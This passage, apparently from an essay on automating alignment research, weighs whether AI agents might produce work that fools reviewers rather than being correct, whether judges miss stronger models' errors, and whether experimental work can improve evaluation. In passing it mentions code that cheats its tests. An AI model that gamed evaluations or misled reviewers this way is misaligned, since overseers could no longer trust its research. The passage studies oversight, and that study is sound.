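The 2022 discussion of Leike's plan addressed a similar question. One participant imagined 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals that would look promising to a reviewer, of which only 2¹⁰⁰ were correct. A system that picked a promising proposal at random would almost never pick a correct one. Christiano replied that the same calculation applies to a human author and is little evidence of how hard good work is. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when evaluations are short. With longer evaluations and informed critics looking for flaws, he expected good work to soon become easier than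 fooling the reviewer, depending on the field.

Other participants answered that most human authors are trying to be right and can observe some of their own reasoning, so they don't pick at random from whatever looks convincing. Carlsmith similarly notes that reviewers often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research, so they don't have to judge the work from the paper alone. They have less such evidence about an AI system. This seems to be the most important difference, and better ways of examining models could reduce it.

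There is some evidence that AI agents produce very similar research. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, 98% of the methods for one failure used the same basic approach, and 95% did for another. The agents in Wen and colleagues' project also converged on a few ideas, but assigning each agent a different starting point largely prevented this. Agents that pursue different methods can still share an assumption about what the score means.

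The evidence that AI errors are harder to notice is weaker. Experts saw the faults in both papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned, but those experts had spent months on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of a stronger model's errors, which is more worrying, but they used problems with known answers.

### Whether checkable work can help with the rest

Carlsmith, more constructively, argues that agents could first do an enormous amount of experimental research and use it to improve how conceptual research is evaluated. They could test many forms of scalable oversight, study how training generalizes, and develop tools for examining a model's internals. Anthropic similarly hopes that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many fields, developers could use those methods to train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project.

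He also expects economic pressure to help, since companies need good evaluation to automate most kinds of valuable work. One critic responded that this applies mainly to work whose failures are obvious. People notice when code that cheated its tests doesn't do its job, but a flaw in a safety assessment, like a flaw in a bridge's design, may go unnoticed for years before it leads to disaster.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the experimental work is as clear-cut as it looks. An agent that searches for misbehavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. These small decisions affect the judgement about whether the evidence is adequate. Carlsmith concedes part of this, since he thinks combining the evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of that work themselves to reach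 an alignment MVP.

His reply is strong, because better evaluation tools would help even if they fell short of what is needed. But the reply depends on transfer that nobody could measure directly. Wen and colleagues could tell that their production trial had brought no clear improvement only because they could still score the outcome.

In one proposal from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to check. These studies would be scored by how well a second agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the whole body. This would give developers a number to improve and reviewers much less to read. But if the original research rested on a false assumption, the new studies would score well for reproducing the same false conclusions. Reviewers would still have to notice the assumption, though they would be more likely to spot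 it in a few studies than in thousands.
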